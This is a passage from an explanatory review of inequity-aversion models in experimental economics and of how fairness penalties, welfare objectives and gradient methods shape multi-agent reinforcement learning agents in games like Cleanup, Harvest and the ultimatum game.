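where xᵢ is that person's payoff and xⱼ is the other's. The α term applies when person i is behind and the β term when person i is ahead. In a larger group, each person compares their payoff with everyone else's and averages the penalties. The model assumes that α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 but less than 1. Someone with β above 1 would throw money away just to reduce their lead, like the algorithm that preferred (19, 19) to (60, 20).

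Suppose the pie is 1 and the proposer offers a share s below one half. The responder would be behind by 1 − 2s, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both players with 0 and no gap, so it is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts if

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

The threshold is 25% when α = 0.5, a third when α = 1, and about 45% when α = 5. It never reaches one half, so every responder in this model accepts an even split. Responders also accept offers above half, because accepting is then worth s − β(2s − 1), which is positive for any β below 1. The model therefore can't explain why some Au and Gnau responders rejected generous offers.

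An accepted offer is worth (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) to the proposer. Each extra dollar offered costs the proposer a dollar and narrows the gap by two dollars, so offering more is worthwhile only if 2β > 1. A proposer with β above 0.5 therefore offers half, and one with β below 0.5 offers as little as the responder will accept. This is why Ann preferred the even split at a weight of 0.6 but not at 0.25 in the earlier example.

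Proposers usually don't know the responder's α, which can lead even a selfish proposer to make a generous offer. Fehr and Schmidt suppose that 30% of people have α = 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. An offer of a quarter would then be accepted 60% of the time, giving a selfish proposer 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45 on average. An offer of a third would be accepted 90% of the time and give 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60. An offer of 4/9 would always be accepted but leave the proposer 0.56. A selfish proposer therefore does best by offering a third, so an observer can't infer from that offer that the proposer cares about fairness.

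Competition can make inequity aversion irrelevant. In one experiment, nine proposers made offers to a single responder, who could accept only the highest. Within about six rounds, the responder was getting the whole sum in all four countries tested. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this happens whatever the players' values of α and β. No single proposer can bring about an equal outcome, and one who loses the bidding ends up with less than the responder anyway, so that proposer can do better by bidding slightly more.

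A similar problem arises in public goods games. In a four-player game where each unit contributed returns half a unit to every player, one player with β below 0.5 is enough in this model to make all four contribute nothing. This can change if players can pay to reduce each other's payoffs after seeing the contributions, because a single player who cares enough about inequality can then credibly threaten free riders. Even selfish players may then contribute. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 73% of players contributed nothing in the final round when punishment was not available, while about 80% contributed everything when it was. Agents given an inequity-averse reward could therefore still behave selfishly if the rules leave none of them able to prevent an unequal result.

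The formula does not fit behavior in the dictator game. Because its penalty is linear, it predicts that a dictator will give either half or nothing, depending on whether β is above or below 0.5. In one experiment, about 20% gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt accept that this refutes the linear version, and suggest a penalty that rises more steeply as the dictator's lead grows. For example, if a dictator who gives a share s has utility (1 − s) − b(1 − 2s)² and b is at least 0.25, the best gift is 1/2 − 1/(8b), which is a quarter of the pie when b = 0.5. An engineer who wants an agent to choose intermediate splits could use a curved penalty like this one.

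### How well the evidence supports the model

Fehr and Schmidt chose values of α and β that fitted ultimatum-game results, then used them to predict behaviour in other games. In *Experimental economics*, Binmore and Shaked (2010) used this work as a case study to argue that experimental economics needed stricter standards.

An earlier pamphlet, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (Shaked, 2005), points out that an offer of half shows only that the proposer's β is at least 0.5, but Fehr and Schmidt gave all such people, 40% of the population, a β of 0.6. Their numbers give the proposer an 83% chance of getting everything in a game where five responders compete for the offer. That is close to the experimental result, in which about 80% of responders were willing to accept 2% of the pie or less. Shaked calculates that a β of 0.84 would fit the ultimatum offers equally well but reduce the chance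 to 50%. The ultimatum data also can't show how α and β are related across people unless researchers observe the same person in both roles.

In their reply, *On Inequity Aversion* (2009), Fehr and Schmidt pointed out that they had called their test crude and had never claimed that ultimatum game results identify a single distribution. To Binmore and Shaked's charge that they had changed the numbers to suit new data, they answered that their later papers used two types of people instead of four mainly to simplify the mathematics, and kept the same two types throughout. They also criticised their opponents' preferred explanation, that the laboratory setting triggers a social norm, because it could fit any result unless a theory specified which norm is triggered.

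In *Blaming the messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2010) defended the model with a wider body of experiments. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked said neither reply had challenged their facts, but agreed that social preferences are real.

The critics have the better argument about the parameter values. The 1999 paper's β = 0.6 is an assumption, so an engineer who uses it should test how much the agent's behaviour depends on it. Even well-measured values may not transfer between settings. When the same people play several games, the model predicts average behaviour better than individual choices. But the acceptance threshold and the result for competing proposers follow from the formula and hold for any mix of people.

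### Total payoff, the worst-off and intentions

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000) proposed in *ERC* that people care about both their own payoff and their share of the total, and ideally want an equal share. Suppose three people could get 5 each, or 5, 9 and 1. The first person gets a third of the total either way, so in this model the two outcomes are equally good for that person. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the second outcome lowers the first person's utility by 2α + 2β.

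In an experiment by Güth and van Damme (1998), a proposer divided money among themselves, a responder who could reject the division, and a third person who had no say. Proposers gave the third person very little, and responders rarely rejected a division for that reason. The Bolton–Ockenfels model would predict this behavior, but the behavior contradicts the Fehr–Schmidt model only if people are strongly averse to inequality.

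Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, challenged both models. They asked people to choose between 400 for each player and an option that gave the chooser 400 and the other player 750. Anyone with α above 0 should prefer the first option, but about two thirds chose the second. When the second option also cost the chooser 25, about half still took it. Charness and Rabin explain this with a utility of the form

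(1 − w) · own payoff + w · [v · lowest payoff + (1 − v) · total payoff]

where w is the weight on other people's interests and v is the importance of the worst-off compared with the total.

This formula alone can't explain why anyone rejects an offer of $2 out of $10, since rejecting it lowers the responder's payoff, the lowest payoff and the total. Charness and Rabin therefore add that people care less about those who have behaved badly, and may even want to hurt them. Results also depend on who takes part. In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2006), Fehr, Naef and Schmidt found that people who were not studying economics cared much less about the total than economics students did.

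Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether responders judge a proposer's intentions. The proposer chose between two fixed ways to divide 10 points. One always gave 8 to the proposer and 2 to the responder, and the experimenters varied the other:

| Alternative to the 8–2 split (proposer–responder) | Responders who rejected 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
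| none (8–2 was the only option) | 18% |
| 10–0 | 9% |

Any model based only on final payoffs predicts the same rejection rate in every row. Responders were far more likely to reject 8–2 when the proposer could have chosen an even split. Yet 18% rejected it when the proposer had no choice, so intentions don't fully explain the rejections.

Matthew Rabin had already modelled intentions in 1993, by assuming that people reward kindness and punish hostility. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out of their model because including them requires a harder kind of game theory, and Rabin's model covered only two-player games.

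To reproduce these choices, a training reward would have to depend on what the other side could have offered as well as on the final payoffs. A laboratory responder knows what the other side could have offered, but an agent buying a used car usually lacks the equivalent information, which is the lowest price the seller could have accepted.

### Fairness ideals and self-interest

In most of these experiments, participants receive money they did not earn, and the experimenter assigns their roles at random. Fehr and Schmidt cite these conditions to justify treating equal payoffs as the fair outcome. People disagree more about what is fair when they have produced the money themselves.

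In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned Norwegian business students a rate of return that would either double or quadruple their investment. After learning their rate, the students chose how much to invest. Pairs of students then pooled their earnings, and each student proposed how to divide the total.

Suppose Ann invests 200 and gets back 800, while Ben invests 100 and gets back 200, so they have 1,000 to divide. A strict egalitarian would give each of them 500. A libertarian would let them keep what they produced, 800 and 200. A liberal egalitarian would hold them responsible for how much they invested but not for their luck, and so would give Ann 667 and Ben 333. Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 44% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38% were liberal egalitarians and 18% were libertarians.

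An agent that penalises unequal payoffs implements the strict egalitarian view. A designer could instead use another reference point, such as shares in proportion to investment, but would then have to measure what each party contributed and decide which differences were due to luck.

People also tend to favour the view that benefits them. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments based on a lawsuit over a traffic accident. In each pair, one participant played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant. They read the same evidence and negotiated a settlement, and both lost money if they delayed. Before negotiating, they privately predicted what a judge would award and earned a bonus for accuracy. Plaintiffs' predictions were about $14,500 higher than defendants', in a case worth at most $100,000. The further apart a pair's predictions were,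 the less likely they were to settle.

In another version, some pairs learned their roles only after reading the evidence, and 6% of them failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew their roles from the start. This suggests that people interpret evidence in their own favour as they read it. Having participants list the weaknesses in their own case helped, but warning them about the bias did not help much.

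A company that trains a negotiating agent on its employees' judgments of fair deals may therefore teach it a standard that favours the company. To guard against this, the company could have people judge the deals before they learn which side the agent will represent.

### Norms for a language model acting on someone's behalf

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, tested whether people apply the same norms when someone lets a language model decide for them. Their two experiments had 2,658 participants, from samples chosen to be representative of the UK and the US. Participants rated how socially appropriate each decision was and could earn a bonus for matching the most common rating, so the ratings reflect what people believe others approve of.

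In the first experiment, 1,153 British participants rated how appropriate each of the 11 whole-pound splits of £10 was in a dictator game. Some read that a person was deciding, and the others read that the person had delegated the decision to a language model. Both groups rated the even split most appropriate, but participants rated eight of the 11 splits lower when the model decided. The difference for the even split was about 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, the difference was larger for splits that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient.

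In the second experiment, 1,505 American participants rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. They did not judge rejections by a language model significantly differently from rejections by a person. They rated rejecting an offer of more than half the total as 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate when a model made the offer than when a person did, but they rated rejecting a low offer from a model as no more appropriate. The study's abstract describes rejecting machines' offers in general as more appropriate, but the results support this only for offers above half.

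Niszczota and Antoniou infer that people think a delegate should not be too generous with its user's money. That is plausible, although some participants may have seen a very generous offer as a mistake that the responder should not exploit.

What people say is appropriate may also differ from what they do. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to reject low offers from an AI system than from a person. An agent trained to make the lowest offer that people accept from each other might therefore lose deals.

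The Fehr–Schmidt formula describes people who spend their own money on fairness, but an agent with the same preferences spends its user's money. In a one-off negotiation over $1,000, an agent with α = 0.5 would reject an offer of $200, even if its user would rather have the money. An agent with β = 0.6 would offer half, even if its user wanted to offer less. The 2026 ratings suggest that the public would accept both decisions, but they don't show that the user would. A designer could ask users what they would accept and offer before setting α and β.

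## Simulations in which each agent's reward contains a fairness term

Designers can include the Fehr–Schmidt penalties in an agent's training reward, so that the agent learns by trial and error to avoid unequal payoffs. Researchers have tried this in simple bargaining games and in video-game-like worlds. The agents sometimes share evenly or protect a common resource, but the results depend heavily on the penalty weights, the learning algorithm and what the agents can observe.

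### Learning automata that divide 100 points

De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, had agents play the ultimatum game with 100 points. The proposer was a *learning automaton*, a very simple learner that keeps a bell curve of possible demands. In each round it tries the average of the curve and a random draw from it. If the draw earns more utility, the average moves towards the draw, and otherwise it moves away. The responder did not learn, and rejected any offer that gave it negative utility under the Fehr–Schmidt formula. With α = 0.6, these were offers below about 27 points.

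| Proposer's β | Can the responder reject? | Points the formula predicts the proposer will keep | Average points kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | no | 50 | 50.1 |
| 0.3 | no | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | yes | 72.7 | 72.3 |

De Jong and colleagues' agents learned to play as the formula predicts. The researchers conclude that the agents learned to play in a "human" way, but people behave differently. In the survey of experiments they cite, people offer about 40% on average and responders reject 16% of offers, while the automaton offered about 28%. The responder would need α = 2 to force an offer of 40%. The automaton also had 10,000 rounds to find the lowest offer that a fixed responder would accept, whereas a person in a one-off game has to guess.

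The threat of rejection made learning harder, because the proposer's utility rises with its demand until the demand is rejected, then drops abruptly to zero. In a second game, two agents made demands simultaneously, and the standard learning rule failed to maintain a valid division in any of 1,000 runs. De Jong and colleagues therefore limited how far the average could move in one round, and made an agent lower its demand if both of its trial demands earned nothing. The agents then settled on about 48 points each in every run. But they conceded after failed deals because the learning rule required it, so their concessions are not evidence of a preference for equality.

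Equal shares can also result from agents learning at the same speed. In a three-agent ultimatum game, the first two agents took their shares in turn and the third got the rest. The first agent could have taken about 64 points without causing a rejection. Instead, the first two averaged 41 each and left 18 for the third, because both raised their demands at the same pace until they reached the third agent's limit.

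### Inequity aversion in games with many steps

In a game with many steps, agents receive rewards at different times. If Ann eats an apple now and Ben eats one two steps later, a step-by-step comparison puts Ann ahead first and then Ben, even though they end up equal. In their 2018 work, Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by comparing running totals in which older rewards count for less. Agent j's total at step t is

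eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

where rⱼ(t) is the agent's reward at that step, γ is the discount factor and λ is a second number that controls how fast old rewards fade. If γλ = 0.9, Ann's total has fallen from 1 to 0.81 by the time Ben eats his apple. Ben's total is then 1, so the gap is only 0.19.

The training reward of agent i, in a group of N agents, is

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

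This is the Fehr–Schmidt formula with running totals in the penalties instead of final payoffs. Each agent can see everyone's total at every step.

Hughes and colleagues loosely describe the α penalty as envy and the β penalty as guilt. They tested each with groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. These weights have a larger effect than they would in a one-off game, because an agent incurs the penalty again at every step until the gap fades. If γλ = 0.9, a gap of one apple adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 over time. An agent that eats an apple and moves ahead of all four others then loses 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 in total, so eating is still worthwhile. An agent that falls one apple behind one other agent loses 5/4 × 10 = 12.5, far more than an apple is worth.

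In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt penalty earned much more than selfish groups did, and two agents in each group regularly cleaned up large amounts of waste. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others to eat. The envy penalty did not help in Cleanup. It gives agents a reason to fine each other, but fines don't make cleaning more attractive.

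The guilt penalty works only if it is common in the group. Hughes and colleagues explain this with a model of short-term payoffs. Suppose a cooperator earns 0, a defector earns 1, and a fraction p of a large group cooperates. The average payoff is 1 − p, so a defector earns p more than the average. If the penalty is w times that difference, defecting is worth 1 − wp. With w = 2, defecting is worse than cooperating only when more than half of the group cooperates. Selfish agents can therefore easily exploit agents with the guilt penalty, which Hughes and colleagues list as a limitation.

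In Harvest, the envy penalty helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. Agents in both games can fine each other with a beam that takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. An agent with the envy penalty has a strong reason to fine another that is collecting a lot of apples, because the fine wipes out the other's lead. The others then learn to harvest less, and the apples keep growing. This is a wasteful way to protect the apples, since the group loses a large part of its reward to fines. The guilt penalty helped only a little, because an agent's lead in Harvest depends on how the nearby apples happen to be arranged and doesn't reliably show whether the agent is overharvesting.

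Hughes and colleagues also tested penalties that arrived some time after the inequality arose, and the delay removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup and of envy in Harvest. Overharvesting brings apples immediately but does its damage much later, which makes it hard for a learning algorithm to connect the damage with its cause. An immediate penalty provides an earlier signal. The agents may therefore have cooperated partly because the penalty was well timed, and a well-timed penalty unrelated to fairness might also have worked.

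Two smaller tests, modelled on the dictator game, are better evidence of what the agents prefer. In each test, two agents were in separate rooms and one had a button. Agents with the guilt penalty pressed a button that sent their own remaining apples to the other room. Agents with the envy penalty pressed a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, although this gained them no apples. Selfish agents never pressed either button. The envy penalty thus taught agents to level down. The same problem arises when a measure of equality gives a perfect score to zero payoffs.

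### How these agents have performed since 2018

Later researchers have mostly used inequity-averse agents as a baseline for their own methods, and have often got poor results from them. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents. In a harder version of Cleanup, where cleaning failed half the time, inequity-averse pairs earned 0.14 per step and selfish pairs 0.12. In Harvest, inequity-averse pairs earned 0.43 and selfish pairs 0.49, although that comparison used a single random seed.

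Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) tested larger groups in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. In a version of Harvest with seven agents, inequity-averse agents either almost stopped collecting apples or fired beams at one another, and the group's total reward averaged −1,935 per episode. Apples always give a positive reward, so the total can be negative only if agents use the beam. In Cleanup, agents with a strong guilt penalty stopped eating altogether.

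These studies differ from the 2018 work by Hughes and colleagues in their learning algorithms, group sizes and maps, so they do not refute its results, but they suggest that those results are fragile. The same formula can lead to cooperation, fighting or inactivity, and a designer cannot predict which.

One likely cause is that the running totals include only past rewards. Mohamed and colleagues point out that these totals make a cleaner look much worse off than an agent that has just eaten an apple, even though the cleaner's work will soon bring it apples too. The guilt penalty then discourages eating just when food is available. Hughes and colleagues had already named the reliance on past outcomes as a weakness of their method.

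Wei and colleagues replaced the running totals with the rewards that each agent goes on to collect. If the agent's own future return is x and the other's is y, its training objective is

(a·x^ρ + (1 − a)·y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on its own return and ρ controls how much inequality matters. At ρ = 1 this is a weighted sum, and lower values of ρ penalise unequal returns more. In Cleanup they used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. Returns of 5 each then score 5, while 10 for the other agent and nothing for itself scores only about 1.7.

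Both agents learned to clean in nine out of ten runs, compared with two out of ten for inequity-averse agents and none for selfish agents. The pairs earned 0.31 per step in Cleanup and 0.72 in Harvest, well above either baseline. But this objective also rewards an agent directly for the other's gains, so the improvement can't all be attributed to fairness. When Wei and colleagues varied the two settings separately in Cleanup, more weight on the other agent increased the total amount of cleaning. A lower ρ left that total about the same but made the agents share the work and the apples more evenly.

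Other researchers replaced the penalties with *Social Value Orientation*, a measure from psychology of how a person divides resources between themselves and others. The designer gives each agent a target balance between its own reward and the average of the others' rewards, and the agent loses training reward when the actual balance differs from the target. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), McKee, Gemp and colleagues found that agents trained in groups with mixed targets learned more general and more successful policies than agents from uniform groups. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues found that training an agent against such a mixed group sometimes helped it play with unfamiliar partners.

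### Separate value tables for payoff and fairness

Agents can also learn to split evenly without a fairness term if they bargain with the same partner many times. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Decoding fairness* using *Q-learning*, in which an agent keeps a table estimating each action's value in each situation, including future rewards. Two agents repeatedly played an ultimatum game with three possible offers, one of them an even split. Each agent chose its action based on what both had done in the previous round.

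Rejecting an offer can raise the responder's total reward in such a game. Suppose the responder has been getting 0.3 of the pie and starts to insist on 0.5. If the proposer gives in after one rejection, the responder loses 0.3 once and gains 0.2 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, those gains are worth 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1.8, which is more than the 0.3 lost. In general, insisting on half raises the responder's total reward if the discount factor is more than twice the low offer. A short-sighted responder, or one that already gets nearly half, has little reason to insist.

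In the simulations, the agents nearly always chose the even split when the low offer was 0.1, but chose the two offers about equally often when the low offer was 0.45. Agents that discounted the future heavily, or whose new experiences quickly overwrote old ones, usually settled on the low offer.

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, used this game to test a fairness objective. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder chooses one of the same numbers as the least it will accept. Each agent has one table for its payoff and another for fairness. The fairness table learns from a separate reward r, which both agents receive whenever their payoffs are equal. Each agent then picks the action with the highest value of

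(1 − ω) · payoff value + ω · fairness value

where ω is the weight on fairness. With no weight on fairness, both agents already chose 0.5 about 85% of the time. (Zhang and colleagues define this case as ω = 0 but in one place print it as ω = 1.)

Using two tables differs slightly from adding a fairness term to a single reward, because the algorithm updates each table as if the agent would pursue only that table's goal from the next round on. The two estimates can therefore be based on different future behaviour, and the agent's actual behaviour may match neither.

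More weight on fairness made proposers fairer, but its effect on responders changed direction twice. With r = 0.2 for the first three rows, the agents usually behaved as follows:

| Weight on fairness (ω) | Proposer offers | Least the responder accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | mostly 0.5, sometimes 0.3 | mostly 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | mostly 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | mostly 0.5 |
| close to 1 | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 about equally often |

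Zhang and colleagues describe the responders at intermediate weights as forgiving and compare this with everyday experience, but the rewards suggest a simpler explanation. At low weights, the responder has to insist on 0.5 because the proposer would otherwise offer less. At ω = 0.5, the proposer's own fairness objective keeps its offers at 0.5, so the responder's minimum matters only when the proposer occasionally makes a random low offer in order to explore. Accepting 0.3 is then worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 in that round. Rejecting it leaves both agents with zero, which counts as equal and earns a fairness reward worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the responder does better by accepting. At ω = 0.8, accepting is worth 0.06 and rejecting is worth 0.16, so the responder becomes strict again.

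The fairness reward for failed deals causes a bigger problem when ω is close to 1. Responders then insist on 0.8 about a third of the time and so reject even splits, because they get as much fairness reward for a rejected deal as for an even split. An evaluator who measured only fairness would not notice the lost deals. A designer could prevent these rejections by giving the fairness reward only when the agents reach a deal.

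Zhang and colleagues also tested a proposer that was trained only on payoff and could remember its own last offer but not the responder's last minimum. When the responder gave little or no weight to fairness, both agents settled on 0.3 almost every time. The 85% figure therefore depends on what the proposer can observe. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) concludes from the earlier simulations that agents' own incentives are enough to produce fairness, but this result shows that they are enough only in some settings. When the responder gave more weight to fairness, the agents returned to even splits, although the proposer still maximised only its own payoff. A designer who controls only one side of a negotiation may therefore be able to make the outcome fairer, at least if the two agents meet many times.

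### Changing the learning step instead of the reward

In 2025, *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* introduced FCGrad, a method that changes how agents learn from their rewards without changing the rewards themselves. Many algorithms improve a policy by following a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the expected return fastest. Under FCGrad, each agent calculates one gradient for its own return and another for the group's average return. If the two gradients point more than 90 degrees apart, they conflict, and the agent follows the gradient for whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return. Otherwise, it follows a weighted mix of the two.

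Suppose an agent's own gradient is (1, 0) and the group's is (−1, 1). If the agent earns less than the group average, the adjusted direction is (0.5, 0.5). A small step in this direction raises the agent's return and leaves the group's almost unchanged, because the direction is at right angles to the group's gradient. If the agent earns more than the average, the adjusted direction is (0, 1), which helps the group without reducing the agent's own return.

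FCGrad was tested on games including a coin game with a green agent and a red agent. Picking up any coin earns 1, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2. On average, 15 out of 16 coins are green. The group earns most if the agents collect every coin and each takes only its own colour, which gives green 15 and red 1 for every 16 coins. If they still collect every coin but red takes k of the green ones, green gets 15 − 3k and red gets 1 + k. Their returns are equal at k = 3.5, when each gets 4.5. Equality raises red's return from 1 to 4.5 but cuts the group's total from 16 to 9.

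The other tests used four agents in Cleanup and Harvest, with some starting closer to the apples than others. The table shows the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns, which is lower when the returns are more equal.

| Training method | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Group return only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
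| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

Inequity aversion gave the most equal returns in Harvest, but the agents earned little. In Cleanup, agents trained with it never learned to cooperate. FCGrad's returns in Harvest were nearly as equal and much higher, and in Cleanup its agents earned about as much as agents trained on the group's return. These results are averages over only four random seeds.

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* also proves that each agent's return converges to the group average. The proof assumes, among other things, that the two gradients keep conflicting as long as returns are unequal, which the paper notes may not hold in practice. The guarantee that neither return falls covers small changes to one agent's policy, but in training all the agents change at once, and one agent's update can reduce another's return. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the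 method than the proofs are.

### Seeing and comparing other agents' rewards

Most of these methods give agents information about each other's rewards and count a reward of 1 the same for every agent. Agents that belong to different companies would rarely have such information, and their reward scales could be completely different.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, tested agents with different reward scales. Ten agents played Harvest, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. The low-reward agents earned less even when they collected as many apples as the high-reward agents. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. With Social Value Orientation, the low-reward agents learned to target the high-reward agents with a beam that removes an agent from the game for 25 steps.

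Demir and colleagues therefore rescaled each agent's running total to

(e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

and compared these scores instead. Like the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, this measures each agent against its own range. They also let designers set stronger penalties for agents with more influence over the game, and replaced global information with reports from agents nearby. With these changes, both types of agent harvested actively and used the beam less. The rescaling has a weakness, however. An agent whose total has just reached a new high gets a score of 1, however small that total is, so an agent that has always been poor can look as well off as a rich one.

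Mohamed and colleagues removed the need for agents to see one another's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then uses that model to estimate what it would have earned in another agent's place. It also estimates how much it could expect to earn from that position in the future, so an agent that is cleaning no longer appears badly off just before the apples grow. These estimates replace the true rewards in the inequity-aversion formula.

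In Cleanup, five agents trained this way each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Their total return was about 12% lower than under the most productive method, which rewarded agents for the others' true rewards. But under that method the poorest agent earned nothing, and two of the five did 96% of the cleaning.

The agents still need to see each other's observations and actions during training. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to the area around it, inequity aversion stopped working. The estimates of current rewards remained accurate, but the forecasts of future rewards did not, and agents reacted to reward gaps that did not exist.

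With this method, each agent also judges other agents' outcomes by its own values. In one test, two of the five agents valued each apple at 2 instead of 1. They ate about as many apples as the others and so got about twice the return. The same happened when the agents could see each other's true rewards, so hiding the rewards did not cause the gap in returns.

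## Simulations in which fairness is scored for the whole group

A designer can also score the payoffs of the whole group and train every agent to raise that score. The simplest score is the total. Suppose three agents tend an orchard like the one in Cleanup. If they take turns clearing waste, each eats 3 apples, a total of 9. If one agent does all the cleaning, it eats nothing and the others eat 5 each, a total of 10. Training on the total favours the second arrangement because it produces one more apple, even though it is less fair.

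### How rewarding the total can fail

Rewarding agents for the group's total doesn't always produce a high total either. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, trained seven agents in Cleanup and rewarded each one for every apple that anyone ate. Only two agents learned to harvest. The others cleaned or did nothing, and the group ate about 40 apples per episode, with a Gini index near 0.8. This is another case of the lazy agent problem, which arises because a fully shared reward gives the learning algorithm little information about which of an agent's actions helped.

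The group ate about 120 apples when Xu and colleagues used a fairer objective, described below. A group that maximised the total would have eaten at least that many, so the figure of 40 reflects a failure of learning. Newer learning algorithms might get closer to the maximum.

Sometimes a team needs an unequal division of labour to succeed. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021) trained three pursuers to catch an evader. When the pursuers shared the reward, two of them learned to herd the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. Pursuers rewarded only for their own captures did not coordinate, and caught the evader far less often when they were no faster than it was.

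Grupen and colleagues then gave all three pursuers the same policy, so that swapping two pursuers' positions swaps their actions. Such a joint policy is called *equivariant*. They prove that a pursuer's identity then has no effect on its captures, provided the pursuers are otherwise identical and equally likely to start in any position. This fairness did not reduce the team's success when the pursuers were fast. Slower pursuers needed fixed roles, and the team's success fell steeply once their speed dropped below 90% of the evader's. All three pursuers received the same reward, so the measure of fairness here concerns only who makes the captures, and a team that catches nothing also counts as fair.

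### Fair on average or fair every time

A welfare function, which turns everyone's payoffs into one score, can be ambiguous when payoffs vary from one episode to the next. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann and Ben get (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the score is the lowest payoff. Each gets 5 on average, so the minimum of the average payoffs is 5. But in every episode one of them gets nothing, so the average of the minimums is 0. Multiplying the payoffs is also ambiguous, giving 25 or 0, while adding them gives 10 either way.

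The two scores can recommend different policies. If the alternative to the coin toss is a certain 4 each, agents trained on the minimum of the averages will prefer the toss, while agents trained on the average of the minimums will prefer the certain 4. The minimum of the averages makes sense if the same parties meet many times and their gains add up. The average of the minimums is better for a one-off deal, because the loser of the toss has no later episode to catch up in.

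The choice also affects how the agents learn. A designer can reward the agents with the minimum at the end of each episode, and a standard algorithm will maximise the average of that minimum. Training on the minimum of the averages requires an algorithm that separately estimates each agent's average reward, because it can't be calculated from a single episode.

### Maximising the product of average payoffs

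Xu and colleagues estimate the averages. If Vⱼ is the discounted reward that agent j can expect from the start of an episode, agent i maximises

log Vᵢ + w · (sum of log Vⱼ over all other agents)

where w is the weight on the others. At w = 1 all agents share one objective, which is to maximise the product of their average payoffs, as in the Nash solution. The logarithm makes gains to poor agents count for more. When the algorithm updates a policy, it divides each agent's gain by that agent's average, so an extra apple counts five times as much for an agent that averages 2 apples as for one that averages 10.

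Whether this objective treats a coin toss as fair depends on when it happens. The objective averages over chance events during the episode before taking the logarithm, so a toss for the 10 after the start would count as 5 each. But it takes the logarithm separately for each starting position, so if the starting positions decide who gets the 10, the result counts as unequal. This matters in Cleanup because agents that start near the apples have an advantage, and the episodes lasted only 100 steps.

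For two players, Xu and colleagues calculate how large w must be to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 1. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if (1 + w) log 3 ≥ log 5 + w log 1, which requires w to be at least 0.46. Without the logarithms, w would have to be at least 1. But how much the logarithms lower the required w depends on where the designer sets zero on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the players' incentives unchanged but raises the required w from 0.46 to 0.86.

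In Cleanup, the best weight on the other agents (w) was below 1. With the more stable of two learning algorithms, agents at w = 0.7 ate the most apples and agents at w = 1 did worst, probably because putting full weight on the others makes it hard for an agent to learn from its own actions. At w = 0.2, the agents were too selfish to coordinate the cleaning. Xu and colleagues call untuned concern for the group "uncalibrated altruism" and note that it could require a healthy person to give a kidney to a stranger. Their evidence comes from one game in which apples were plentiful for seven agents, and they have not proved that the learning converges.

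### Penalties for gaps between groups

Some designers care less about differences between individuals than about whether one kind of agent does worse. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of roads shared by human drivers and AI-driven cars, which are better at finding routes. They adapt three definitions from research on discrimination by algorithms:

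- *Demographic parity*: human drivers and AI-driven cars have the same expected payoff.
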